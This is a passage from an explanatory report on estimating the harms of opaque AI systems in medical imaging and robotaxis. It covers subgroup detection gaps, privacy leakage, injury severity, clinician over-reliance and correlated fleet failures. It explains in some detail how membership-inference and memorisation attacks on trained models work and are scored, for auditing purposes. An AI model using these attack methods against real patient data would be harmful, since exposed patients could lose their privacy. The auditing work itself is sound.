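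Whether a gap will appear elsewhere therefore depends on its cause. If men in one hospital have chest drains more often than women, a classifier that relies on drains will miss more collapsed lungs in women. The gap could vanish in a hospital where both have drains equally often, and reverse in one where women have them more often.

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can also favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the overall rates look equal. A hospital where one of these features is rarer would see a gap that did not appear in the original test. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each person's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, although this check is only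 as reliable as the explanations.

### Which pedestrians the detector misses

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern used a public collection of street images to compare how well pedestrian detectors work for people with lighter and darker skin. Standard detectors scored about five percentage points lower on average for people with darker skin. Neither the time of day nor objects blocking the view explained the difference.

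Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), with eight detectors and 8,311 public images. Detection rates were 19.7 percentage points lower for children than for adults and 7.5 points lower for people with dark skin than for people with light skin. The rates for men and women differed by 1.1 points. A later version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, gives the gap for children as 20.1 points and describes the problem as mainly one of age. There is less evidence on skin tone, because the team labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians but the skin tone of only 3,513.

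Neither study tested a deployed system. The detectors came from published research and worked on single camera images, whereas a Waymo also has lidar and radar, which don't depend on skin colour in the same way. The age gap is more likely to carry over to deployed cars, because children are small whichever sensor the car uses. Size may well explain much of that gap, but children are no safer for it.

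A car's detector also processes many images of each pedestrian. Suppose that it misses children in 40% of images and adults in 20%. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing someone in all of ten images would be about 1 in 10,000 for a child and 1 in 10 million for an adult. Both chances are small, but the child's would be about 1,000 times the adult's instead of twice. If the misses all had one lasting cause, such as a coat that blends into the background, the chance of missing someone in all ten images would stay at 40% for a child and 20% for an adult. Nobody can tell from single images which case is closer to the truth.

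Crash records would show directly whether some groups bear more of the risk, but collecting enough of them would take a long time. Even if a company knew exactly how often its cars hit adults, it would need about two dozen crashes with children to have an 80% chance of showing that its cars hit children twice as often. It would also need to know how often its cars encounter children and adults, because the number of crashes depends on how many of each are on the street. The company could count these encounters from its own recordings, but it would have to rely on the same kind of software to recognise the children, and the count would leave out any child the software missed.

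## Estimating how much a model reveals about the people in its training data

A model can harm people it never assesses by revealing information about them from its training data. An X-ray classifier, for example, is trained on images of many thousands of patients and may reveal something about them to anyone who can use it, even if every diagnosis is correct. An assessor can estimate how much an opaque network reveals by attacking it and counting how often the attacks succeed, although nobody can read from the weights what it has kept about a patient. Some training methods also let developers prove a limit on what any attack could achieve.

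### What can leak

Membership inference means trying to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, point out that the harm depends on who else is in the data. Membership reveals little about a person if the data cover the general population, but it reveals that they have cancer if the model was trained on cancer patients to predict how well they will respond to a treatment.

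Memorisation means that the model has stored all or part of a person's record in a retrievable form. An attacker may be able to extract it without already having any of the record, whereas membership inference requires the attacker to have at least part of it.

### How to measure an attack

Networks tend to be slightly more confident about images from their training data than about new ones. But a network can also be highly confident about a new image that is easy to classify, so the attacker compares its confidence with that of similar networks, some of which were not trained on the image.

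To measure the risk for each patient, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore learned from any given patient and about 100 had not. The team converted the models' confidence into scores that roughly follow a bell curve, and calculated

AUC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)].

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are those from the other models, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. The AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record scores it higher than a model that wasn't. If the means are 3 and 2 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.92.

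Another measure is the share of members the attack identifies (its true positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly names (its false positive rate) is very low. Suppose the training data include 10,000 of a city's million inhabitants. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack wrongly names 990 people. If it also identifies 5% of the members, it correctly names 500, so about a third of the names are right, compared with 1% for random guessing.

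### A limit that holds whatever the network has learned

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, A the training procedure and E any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, for all such datasets and sets of results,

P[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. In the pure form, δ is zero. Now let E be all the results from which an attacker would conclude that a certain patient was in the data. If D contains the patient's record and D′ doesn't, the inequality becomes

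true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate.

At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can identify at most 2.72 × 0.1% = 0.27% of members. In the city of a million, that is at most 27 correct names among about 1,000 wrong ones. The same inequality also gives a lower bound on ε. If an attack identifies 5% of members at that false positive rate, ε must be at least ln(5 / 0.1) = ln 50, or about 3.9.

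Developers usually obtain the guarantee by training with DP-SGD. At each training step, the program calculates how each record would change the weights, caps the size of that change, averages the changes and adds random noise. The proof depends on the cap, the noise, the number of steps and the share of records used in each step. Like robustness proofs from randomized smoothing, it doesn't require understanding the network. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, because E can be any set of results.

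The guarantee doesn't prevent a model from applying general patterns it has learned. A model that has learned which blood results are common in people with HIV can flag possible HIV in a patient who was never in its data.

The guarantee may also protect a single record rather than a person. In the pure form, if the limit for each record is ε, the limit for a patient with k records is k × ε. Knolle and colleagues used a mammogram dataset with an average of 18.5 images per woman, so an ε of 1 per image could mean an ε of 18.5 for the average woman, which is no practical protection. When they trained models with an ε of 1 per record, attacks on some patients succeeded more often than the limit for a single record allows. They conclude that full protection has to apply to the patient.

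### Lower bounds from audits, upper bounds from proofs

A privacy audit estimates ε by attacking the training procedure. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical audit. The auditor plants an unusual record, such as a picture with the wrong label, and tests how well an attack can tell models trained with it from models trained without it. A successful attack proves only a lower bound on ε, because a better attack or a more unusual record might reveal more. A proof gives an upper bound because it covers every dataset, record and attack, including attacks that would be impossible in practice.

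Allowing for chance lowers the audit's bound further. Suppose the attack detects the planted record in 50 of 1,000 models trained with it, and wrongly reports it in 1 of 1,000 models trained without it. The ratio of these two rates is 50, which gives an estimated ε of 3.9. *UniAud* (2025) describes how auditors instead use confidence intervals for the two error rates. Here the true positive rate could be as low as 3.7% and the false positive rate as high as 0.56%, so the audit shows only that ε is at least 1.9.

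The gap between the bounds can be very wide. Suppose a proof shows that ε is at most 8 and an audit shows that it is at least 1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best possible attack could identify 0.27% of members if ε is 1, and 99.97% if it is 8. Neither the proof nor the audit shows where the true value lies in that range, so this part of the risk stays unmeasured. If the developers trained the model without differential privacy, there is usually no upper bound below 100% on the share of members an attack could identify.

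Modi and colleagues cite audits of DP-SGD whose lower bounds came within about 30% of the proved ε, which suggests that the proofs do not greatly overstate the leak. But when they changed DP-SGD to regularly drop the records that look most unusual, the audits' lower bound fell to almost zero in some tests, while the proved bound stayed the same. Either the changed method leaks less than the proof allows, or existing audits are too weak to detect the leak. A hospital using this method would also have to check which patients it drops, since those with rare diseases may look unusual.

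Audits can also reveal when a proved bound is wrong. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that this can happen because of bugs in the analysis or the software. An audit reveals an error if its lower bound is higher than the proved upper bound. The same paper examines audits that need only one training run. These are practical for large models, but their lower bounds may stay below the true value however much data the auditor collects.

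### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues attacked models trained on seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency department records. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset included a few patients for whom they succeeded almost every time. Some emergency patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, symptoms and vital signs.

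Larger networks exposed more people. In one comparison of networks trained on photographs of skin conditions, no patient had an attack AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share of patients at or above that level rose to 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10 as the networks grew. The largest networks were also the best at diagnosis, so a hospital that chose a network by its accuracy would have chosen one of those that exposed the most patients.

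The most exposed 1% of emergency records included 31% more records from Black patients than expected from their share of the data. The excess was 18% for patients with cancer and 126% for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared among the most exposed mammograms almost 13 times as often as expected, although the networks were trained only to predict breast density. Small groups tended to be the most exposed, so rarity probably explains part of these differences. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also finds more leakage for minority groups in every dataset it examines.

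Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, measured how much a chest X-ray model's leakage depends on how it is trained. They took networks that others had trained and added a small classifier to each. The ε values in the table are calculated from the inequality above and do not account for sampling error.

| Existing network and added classifier | AUC for diagnosis | Members identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Implied lower bound on ε | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
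|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, simple | 0.733 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, larger | 0.731 | 1.6% | 2.8 | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, simple | 0.772 | 2.9% | 3.4 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, larger | 0.766 | 12.4% | 4.8 | 59.6% |

The larger classifiers leaked far more without diagnosing any better. Much of the difference came from long training. When Askari and Golnari trained the larger RAD-DINO classifier for 5 passes through the data instead of 30, the share of members identified fell from 12.6% to 2.5%, and the classifier diagnosed no worse. The RAD-DINO figures may be high because its developers had already trained it on images from the same collection.

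Like Knolle and colleagues, we count a patient as exposed in the last column if any one of their images is exposed. Askari and Golnari found that this method makes patients with many images look more vulnerable, and that most of the effect disappears when each patient's score is the average across their images.

They also tested whether patients are easier to identify when a network can easily read their age, sex or race from the image. They found practically no connection in the collection shown in the table. Removing much of this information left the leakage unchanged, but with one network it cut the gap in missed diagnoses for patients under 40 from 17 percentage points to 5. A developer who closes a fairness gap may therefore still have the same privacy problem.

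Real attackers rarely have 200 models for comparison. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models using only one other public model, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between the hospitals. On the other hand, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns that an older, widely used attack substantially underestimates leakage.

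### Models that reproduce records

Some hospitals would like to share artificial scans instead of real ones to protect patients' privacy. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, tested networks that generate such scans. They found that the networks had memorised about 37% of the patient data and 69% of the artificial scans were copies of real patients' scans. Smaller networks and larger datasets reduced memorisation, while training for too long increased it.

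Memorisation is harder to tell from good medical reasoning with health records. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that continues a patient's record from its beginning. They removed anything directly related to a sensitive diagnosis and checked whether the model supplied the diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. Given only a patient's age, it never did. Given the first 50 entries, it predicted a mental health diagnosis for 202 patients and was correct for 72% of them, although only 6% of all patients had one.

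Many of these predictions could come from general knowledge. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a blood result that is common in people with HIV. More worryingly, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls, without any obvious clue. Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest changing details such as the patient's age to see whether the prediction disappears, which would point to memorisation. In two examples, the prediction persisted at similar ages. But age also affects the real odds of a disease, so this is a rough test. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without that patient and compare the results, which is the comparison differential privacy is based on.

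They also tried membership inference on 10,000 records and found no significant difference between members and non-members. This result is reassuring about the average patient, but Knolle and colleagues showed that a few patients can still be highly exposed.

Further training doesn't necessarily erase what a model has memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) found that a medical language model retained about 70% of the passages it had memorised after developers trained it further for particular tasks. Those passages came from clinical guidelines and research abstracts, not patient records.

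### What protection costs

The noise and the cap that protect patients also make it harder for a network to learn. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* collects results from many studies.

| Data | Accuracy without protection | Accuracy with protection | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-wave and sensor data | 99.3% | 98.7% | 1 |
| Chest CT | 99.5% | 97.4% | 8 |
| Chest X-rays | 99% | about 90% | 0.3 |
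| Brain MRI | 88% | 78% | 5.6 |
| Skin photographs | 69% | 61% | 10 |
| Skin photographs | 69% | about 43% | 3 |

The tasks in the table differ too much to show how much accuracy is generally lost to privacy protection. At an ε of 8 or 10, the proof also guarantees little protection, since e⁸ is about 3,000. Knolle and colleagues nevertheless found that attacks became less successful as ε fell, and they cite studies in which strong protection reduced accuracy only slightly.

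An average can hide which groups are harmed. To diagnose a rare disease, a network has to learn a lot from a few records, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from each one. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* finds that this protection can severely reduce a model's usefulness for underrepresented groups. The patients who would benefit most from the added privacy may therefore see the largest drop in diagnostic accuracy. Shorter training reduces usefulness less, as Askari and Golnari showed, but it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack.

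### Street video and location traces

Robotaxis record pedestrians, number plates and front doors, and their trip records can show where passengers live and which clinics they visit. Someone who stole these files could get this information without attacking a model, so an audit of the model measures only part of the privacy risk.

Some evidence suggests that models trained on location traces leak information about people in the data. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) found that models that predict where a person will go next memorise parts of people's routines as well as exact places. The more a model had memorised about someone, the easier membership inference became. A robotaxi company could use a similar model to decide where to send empty cars, but that model would be separate from the software that drives them.

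There is little evidence on the driving networks themselves. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey, describes membership inference against vehicle vision in general terms. It also reports that networks trained to resist adversarial attacks, including those with proven robustness, tend to leak more about their training data. A company that makes its sign recognition harder to fool with stickers could therefore make its privacy problem worse.

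The medical figures don't apply to these networks. A pedestrian detector runs inside the car, where outsiders can't easily feed it chosen images, and it outputs positions rather than pictures. But the same person appears in many frames. A ten-second clip at ten frames per second has 100 frames, so an ε of 0.1 per frame could add up to 10 for a pedestrian who appears throughout. To protect her as a person, the company would have to link all the clips in which she appears, which would require it to recognise her.

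Membership inference may also matter less here, since anyone who already has the footage knows that she was on that street. Memorisation is the greater concern, especially in networks that generate street scenes for simulators, because they could reproduce real recordings the way Dar and colleagues' networks reproduced scans. A company could check for this by planting distinctive clips in the training data and searching the generated scenes for copies. Even if it found none, someone else might still be able to extract the clips.

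## Estimating how bad failures are and how much harm they add up to

The same failure can be harmless or fatal. A robotaxi that overlooks a pedestrian may pass her at a safe distance, bump into her at 5 miles per hour or hit her at 40. An X-ray classifier that misses a collapsed lung does no harm if a radiologist reads the image a minute later. Severity depends mostly on conditions outside the network, such as the car's speed, the person it hits, the doctor who checks the score and how fast the disease gets worse. Assessors can study these conditions without knowing how the network works, so opacity hinders this step less than the others. It becomes an obstacle again when they add up the harm across a fleet or many hospitals, because the total depends on which failures happen together.

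### How badly a crash injures people

Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). US police officers use letters: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser injury, C for a possible injury and O for no injury. Waymo counts a crash as serious if the police report gives anyone involved a K or an A. An officer at the roadside can't see internal bleeding, so the letter may not match a hospital's grade.

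Few crashes cause serious injuries, so analysts also estimate severity from the physics. Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's velocity during a collision, and Waymo calls it one of the most important predictors of injury when vehicles collide. If vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ meet at a closing speed v and move on together, the first one's velocity changes by

Δv₁ = v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).

Suppose a 1,600-kilogram car traveling at 30 miles per hour runs into the back of a stopped 2,400-kilogram robotaxi. The robotaxi's velocity changes by 12 miles per hour and the lighter car's by 18. A pedestrian has no airbag and weighs so little that her velocity changes by almost the full speed of the car that hits her.

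In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Such collisions usually cause only dents and scratches. For collisions with a larger change in velocity, or delta-V, analysts estimate the probability of injury from a curve fitted to past crashes. Suppose that of 100 crashes, 41 carry no risk of serious injury, 50 have a delta-V of about 10 miles per hour and a 1% risk, and 9 have a delta-V of about 30 miles per hour and a 20% risk. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3, and the nine crashes with the highest delta-V account for nearly 80% of that total.

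The curve can come from crashes between human drivers, because the forces on a body don't depend on who was driving. The mix of speeds has to come from the robotaxi's own crashes, and it depends partly on the network. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 13 metres to stop on dry asphalt. If the network recognises a pedestrian so late that only 6.5 metres remain for braking, the car hits her at

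30 × √(1 − 6.5 / 13) ≈ 21 miles per hour.

Nobody can work out from the weights how late the network will be, but the company can measure it in recorded drives.

Serious crashes are too rare for a precise estimate of severity. Of the 183 Waymo crashes that injured someone, about three caused serious injury or death. That is 1.6%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.7%.

### Whether a clinician catches the error

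A missed diagnosis leads to harm only if nobody corrects it in time. If clinicians catch a share c of the system's misses, and a share h of the remaining ones causes serious harm, the share of all misses that causes serious harm is

(1 − c) × h.

Radiologists may catch an AI system's misses less often than they find the disease in general, though a hospital might assume the two rates are the same. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* examines 454 cancers in women who had already had cancer in the other breast. Radiologists had found 53.5% of them on mammograms, and an AI system found 59.7%. Of the 183 cancers that the AI missed, the radiologists had found only 38, or 21%. If the two had missed cancers independently, the radiologists would have found about 98 of the 183.

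Ultrasound and other examinations found the cancers that the radiologists had missed on the mammograms. South Korean doctors often combine ultrasound with mammography for such patients, so a miss that does little harm there could do much more harm in a country that relies on mammograms alone.

Those radiologists had read the images without the AI, but a wrong suggestion can make a reader do worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These figures can't be applied directly to a hospital,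 because the AI was simulated and a wrong rating is not always a missed cancer.

Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the share was above 25%. The rate after wrong advice must be higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include some with correct advice. Making their own estimates first may also have made the experts less likely to follow wrong advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

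An assessor has to weigh the harm from wrong advice against the benefit of correct advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after correct advice and 4.8 points less accurate after wrong advice, so the advice improves average accuracy if it is right more than 4.8 / (4.8 + 13.4) = 26% of the time. Students gained 13.0 points from correct advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so for them it has to be right more than 42% of the time. But average accuracy counts every mistake equally, so advice that improves it can still increase deaths.

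Some doctors would have made the same mistake without the AI, so an assessor needs a comparison group. Suppose 60% of doctors who see an AI's wrong diagnosis adopt it, but 40% of doctors without the AI reach the same wrong diagnosis. The AI's effect is then 20 percentage points rather than 60.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. One group was offered ChatGPT's advice on six invented cases, with deliberate errors in the advice for three of them, and the other was offered the unaltered advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors could choose whether to consult the advice, and those offered the flawed version scored significantly lower.

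The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that how much people over-rely on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A hospital therefore has to measure c with its own staff and software, which it could do in practice sessions that include images the system got wrong. Invented errors would be a poor substitute because nobody knows whether they resemble the network's real errors.

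The share h also depends on which cases the system misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers that either the AI or human readers had missed. The median size was 9 millimetres for those the AI missed and 21 millimetres for those the humans missed. There may be more time to find a smaller tumour at the next screening, so the AI's misses could be less harmful on average. However, 26 cases is a small sample, and some small tumours grow fast.

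### From missed cases to people harmed

Suppose that hospitals use a system on a million scans a year, that 10% of the patients have the disease, and that the system misses 10% of these. It then misses

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10,000 cases.

If 5% of the misses lead to serious harm, 500 people a year are seriously harmed. The table varies the miss rate from 8% to 12% and the share of misses that lead to serious harm from 1% to 10%.

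| Miss rate | 1% of misses cause serious harm | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 400 | 800 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 12% | 120 | 600 | 1,200 |

With the share harmed fixed at 5%, the uncertainty about the miss rate changes the total by a factor of 1.5, from 400 to 600. With the miss rate fixed at 10%, the uncertainty about the share harmed changes it by a factor of 10, from 100 to 1,000. If both ranges are 95% ranges for independent quantities that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range spans a factor of

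exp(√[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 10)²]) ≈ 10.4.

Knowing the miss rate exactly would therefore reduce the overall uncertainty only from a factor of 10.4 to a factor of 10.

An assessor with money for one more study should use it to find out what happened to the missed patients. A test on about 860 sick patients is enough to put the miss rate between 8% and 12%. If the assessor then followed 400 missed patients and 20 came to serious harm, the interval for the share harmed would run from 3.1% to 7.6%, or 310 to 760 people a year. Those 400 patients would be hard to find because hospitals often never learn that they missed a disease.

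An estimate of total harm can also be too low if it assumes that clinicians and the system err independently. Suppose the system misses 10,000 cases, and 6.3% of the misses that radiologists don't catch cause serious harm. If radiologists catch 21% of the system's misses, as in the breast cancer data, 7,900 remain and about 500 people are seriously harmed. If they caught 53.5%, as the independence assumption implies, 4,650 would remain and about 290 people would be seriously harmed.

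The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the system flags 5% of the 900,000 healthy patients, 45,000 people may have further tests, and some of those tests carry risks.

### The same average with a much worse day

An expected total doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow a model from insurance in which the total harm over a period is the sum of the harm from each event:

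X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z*ₙ*.

Here n is the random number of events and each Z is the harm from one of them. If events happen independently at an average rate λ, then

mean of X = λ × (average of Z), variance of X = λ × (average of Z²).

Because Z is squared, rare large events affect the variance far more than the mean.

In a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each car might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down in traffic on any day. If the breakdowns are independent, there are on average λ = 3 events a day, each stopping Z = 1 car, so the number of cars stopped per day has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √3 ≈ 1.7. If instead cars never break down alone, but a shared fault stops all 3,000 on one day in 1,000, then λ = 0.001 and Z = 3,000. The mean is still 3, but the variance is 0.001 × 3,000² = 9,000, so the standard deviation is about 95.

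| | Independent breakdowns | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean per day | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 95 |
| Days with no stopped car | 5% | 99.9% |
| Number that 99% of days don't exceed | 8 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 1% of days | 8.5 | 300 |

The last two rows show value at risk and expected shortfall, which Perrier (2025) recommends for AI in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*. The fleet with the shared fault looks safer by value at risk, because its one bad day in 1,000 lies beyond the 99% limit. Expected shortfall reveals the danger because it averages over the worst days.

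The harm can also grow faster than the number of cars. A city can tow away three stalled robotaxis a day, but 3,000 at once could block its ambulances.

A good record is weak evidence against a shared fault. The fleet with the shared fault has a 69% chance of going a year without a stopped car. An assessor who treated the cars as independent would count 1.1 million car-days without a failure and, by the rule of three, conclude that the daily rate is below 3 in a million. But if a fault stops every car at once, the year provides only 365 observations, so the upper bound is 3 / 365, or about 1 in 120 days.

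Even weak dependence matters in a large fleet. If the breakdowns of any two cars on the same day have a correlation ρ, the variance for n cars with daily probability p is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ].

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation for the 3,000 cars rises from 1.7 to 9.6.

### What makes failures happen together

All cars with the same software have the same faults, but they fail at the same time only if something triggers a fault in many of them at once. In June 2026, Waymo recalled robotaxis that could drive into closed freeway work zones. ABC30 Fresno's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, every recalled car had the fault. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 known incidents. The failures came one at a time because a car had to reach such a zone before the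 fault mattered.

An engineer who knows what triggers a fault can use traffic or weather records to estimate how many cars will encounter it at the same time. But nobody knows everything that triggers faults in an opaque network. A pedestrian detector might fail because of an unusual coat, which one car encounters, or because of a certain kind of low sunlight, which hundreds of cars encounter on the same evening. Both faults could produce the same failure rate in a test on separate images, so a company can't tell from the test which of the two fleets in the table it has.

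Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan had a fleet-wide failure on the evening of March 31, 2026. It affected at least 100 cars and left some passengers stuck inside for nearly two hours, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries. Wang, in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, quotes the engineering professor Zhu Xichan, who thinks the cars probably lost contact with the company's central computers and that a fault in the driving software is less likely. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

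An event outside the AI system can also trigger many failures at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that these requests piled up and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote staff handle each car separately.

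Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. That makes 600 minutes of work an hour, half of what 20 assistants can do. If a power cut made every car ask at once, the same 20 assistants would need five hours to answer them all.

In both cities, much of the trouble seems to have come from things the cars shared outside their neural networks. Engineers can look for these shared causes with ordinary methods, such as a fault tree that includes the data link and the remote assistants. For the neural network itself, they can only test how it behaves when many cars meet the same conditions.

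### Whether different models fail on the same cases

A hospital could use a second model to catch the first one's misses. If the two models miss shares p₁ and p₂ of cases and their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Both models err on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent and on 5% if their errors overlap completely. Among the 100,000 sick patients in the calculation above, both models would miss 500 patients if their errors were independent and 5,000 if they overlapped completely. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, both would miss about 2,500.

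Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairs of language models accepted the same false claims. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the different-family pairs shared errors only slightly less often (8.9% of possible errors, compared with 9.8%). With another way of reading the models' judgments, different-family pairs shared slightly more errors than same-family pairs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlap more.

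Medical imaging networks overlap too. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested networks that outline structures such as polyps, brain tumours and the optic disc. They counted roughly the worst third of the outlines as failures and calculated how many independent models a group of M models is worth:

effective number = M / [1 + (M − 1) × ρ].

Here ρ is the average correlation between the failures of two models. Groups of four models built on different pretrained networks were equivalent to 1.56 to 2.92 independent models, depending on the task. Most of these networks were simple add-ons to existing ones, so the failures of finished medical products might overlap either more or less than these did.

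Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, 32 real patient cases, mostly with X-rays. All seven failed the same 11 cases. Each system passed 16% to 25% of the cases, so if their failures had been independent, all seven would have failed the same case about six times. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. Doctors chose difficult cases, so the overlap could be smaller in ordinary practice.

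Comparing models two at a time can underestimate how often a larger group fails together. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all be wrong on a quarter of cases or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 language models all got the same 5.2% of mathematics problems wrong, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The result is based on only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could explain some of them.

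Doctors and models may err on the same patients for the same reason. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026), several networks misclassified the same photographs of skin more often than chance would explain, and doctors' accuracy also fell sharply on those photographs. Poor image quality explained part of the overlap, so for some of these patients a better photograph would help more than another opinion. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals check how often clinicians and a model err on the same patients, which its authors believe no current reporting standard for clinical AI requires.

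## What knowledge of the inside adds to the estimate

An assessor who knows even one fact about how a network reaches its answers can sometimes calculate a failure rate that nobody has measured. Take an X-ray classifier that misses 3% of collapsed lungs when a chest drain is visible and 40% when none is. In a test where 80% of the collapsed lungs have a drain, it misses

0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 40% = 10.4%.

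In an emergency department where only 10% have one, it misses

0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.3%.

An assessor who knows about the drain can work out the 36.3% miss rate from old patient records before the department installs the classifier. Someone who knows only the test result would expect a miss rate of about 10% and would have to count missed cases to find the actual rate. Measuring that rate to within five percentage points takes about 355 cases of collapsed lung, of which the classifier would miss about 129.

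The prediction has a wide margin of error. If the test included 500 collapsed lungs, 100 of them had no drain. With 40 misses among those 100, the 95% interval for their miss rate is 30% to 50%, which puts the emergency department's miss rate between about 28% and 46%. The interval for the test as a whole, about 8% to 13%, is well below that range.

The prediction also depends on having found the right cue. Patients with a drain are often too ill to stand, so staff X-ray them in bed with a portable machine. If the test hospital used the portable machine for every patient with a drain and for nobody else, its results can't show whether the classifier responds to the tube or to something about portable images. Suppose the emergency department uses the portable machine for 60% of its collapsed lungs. If the machine is the real cue, the miss rate there will be

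0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 40% = 17.8%.

The same test results are therefore compatible with both 36.3% and 17.8%. The assessor needs to know what the score depends on, but error rates by subgroup show only what the failures correlate with.

A stress test that erases the tube from the image can show whether the model relies on it, without examining the model's internals, but someone has to suspect the tube first. A tool that suggested which cues to test would therefore be valuable.

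### Explanations after the fact

The most common tools are post hoc explanations, which approximate how a finished model arrives at its outputs. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the score most. SHAP, another method, divides the score among the features of a case. Imagine editing an X-ray to remove the drain, the collapse or both:
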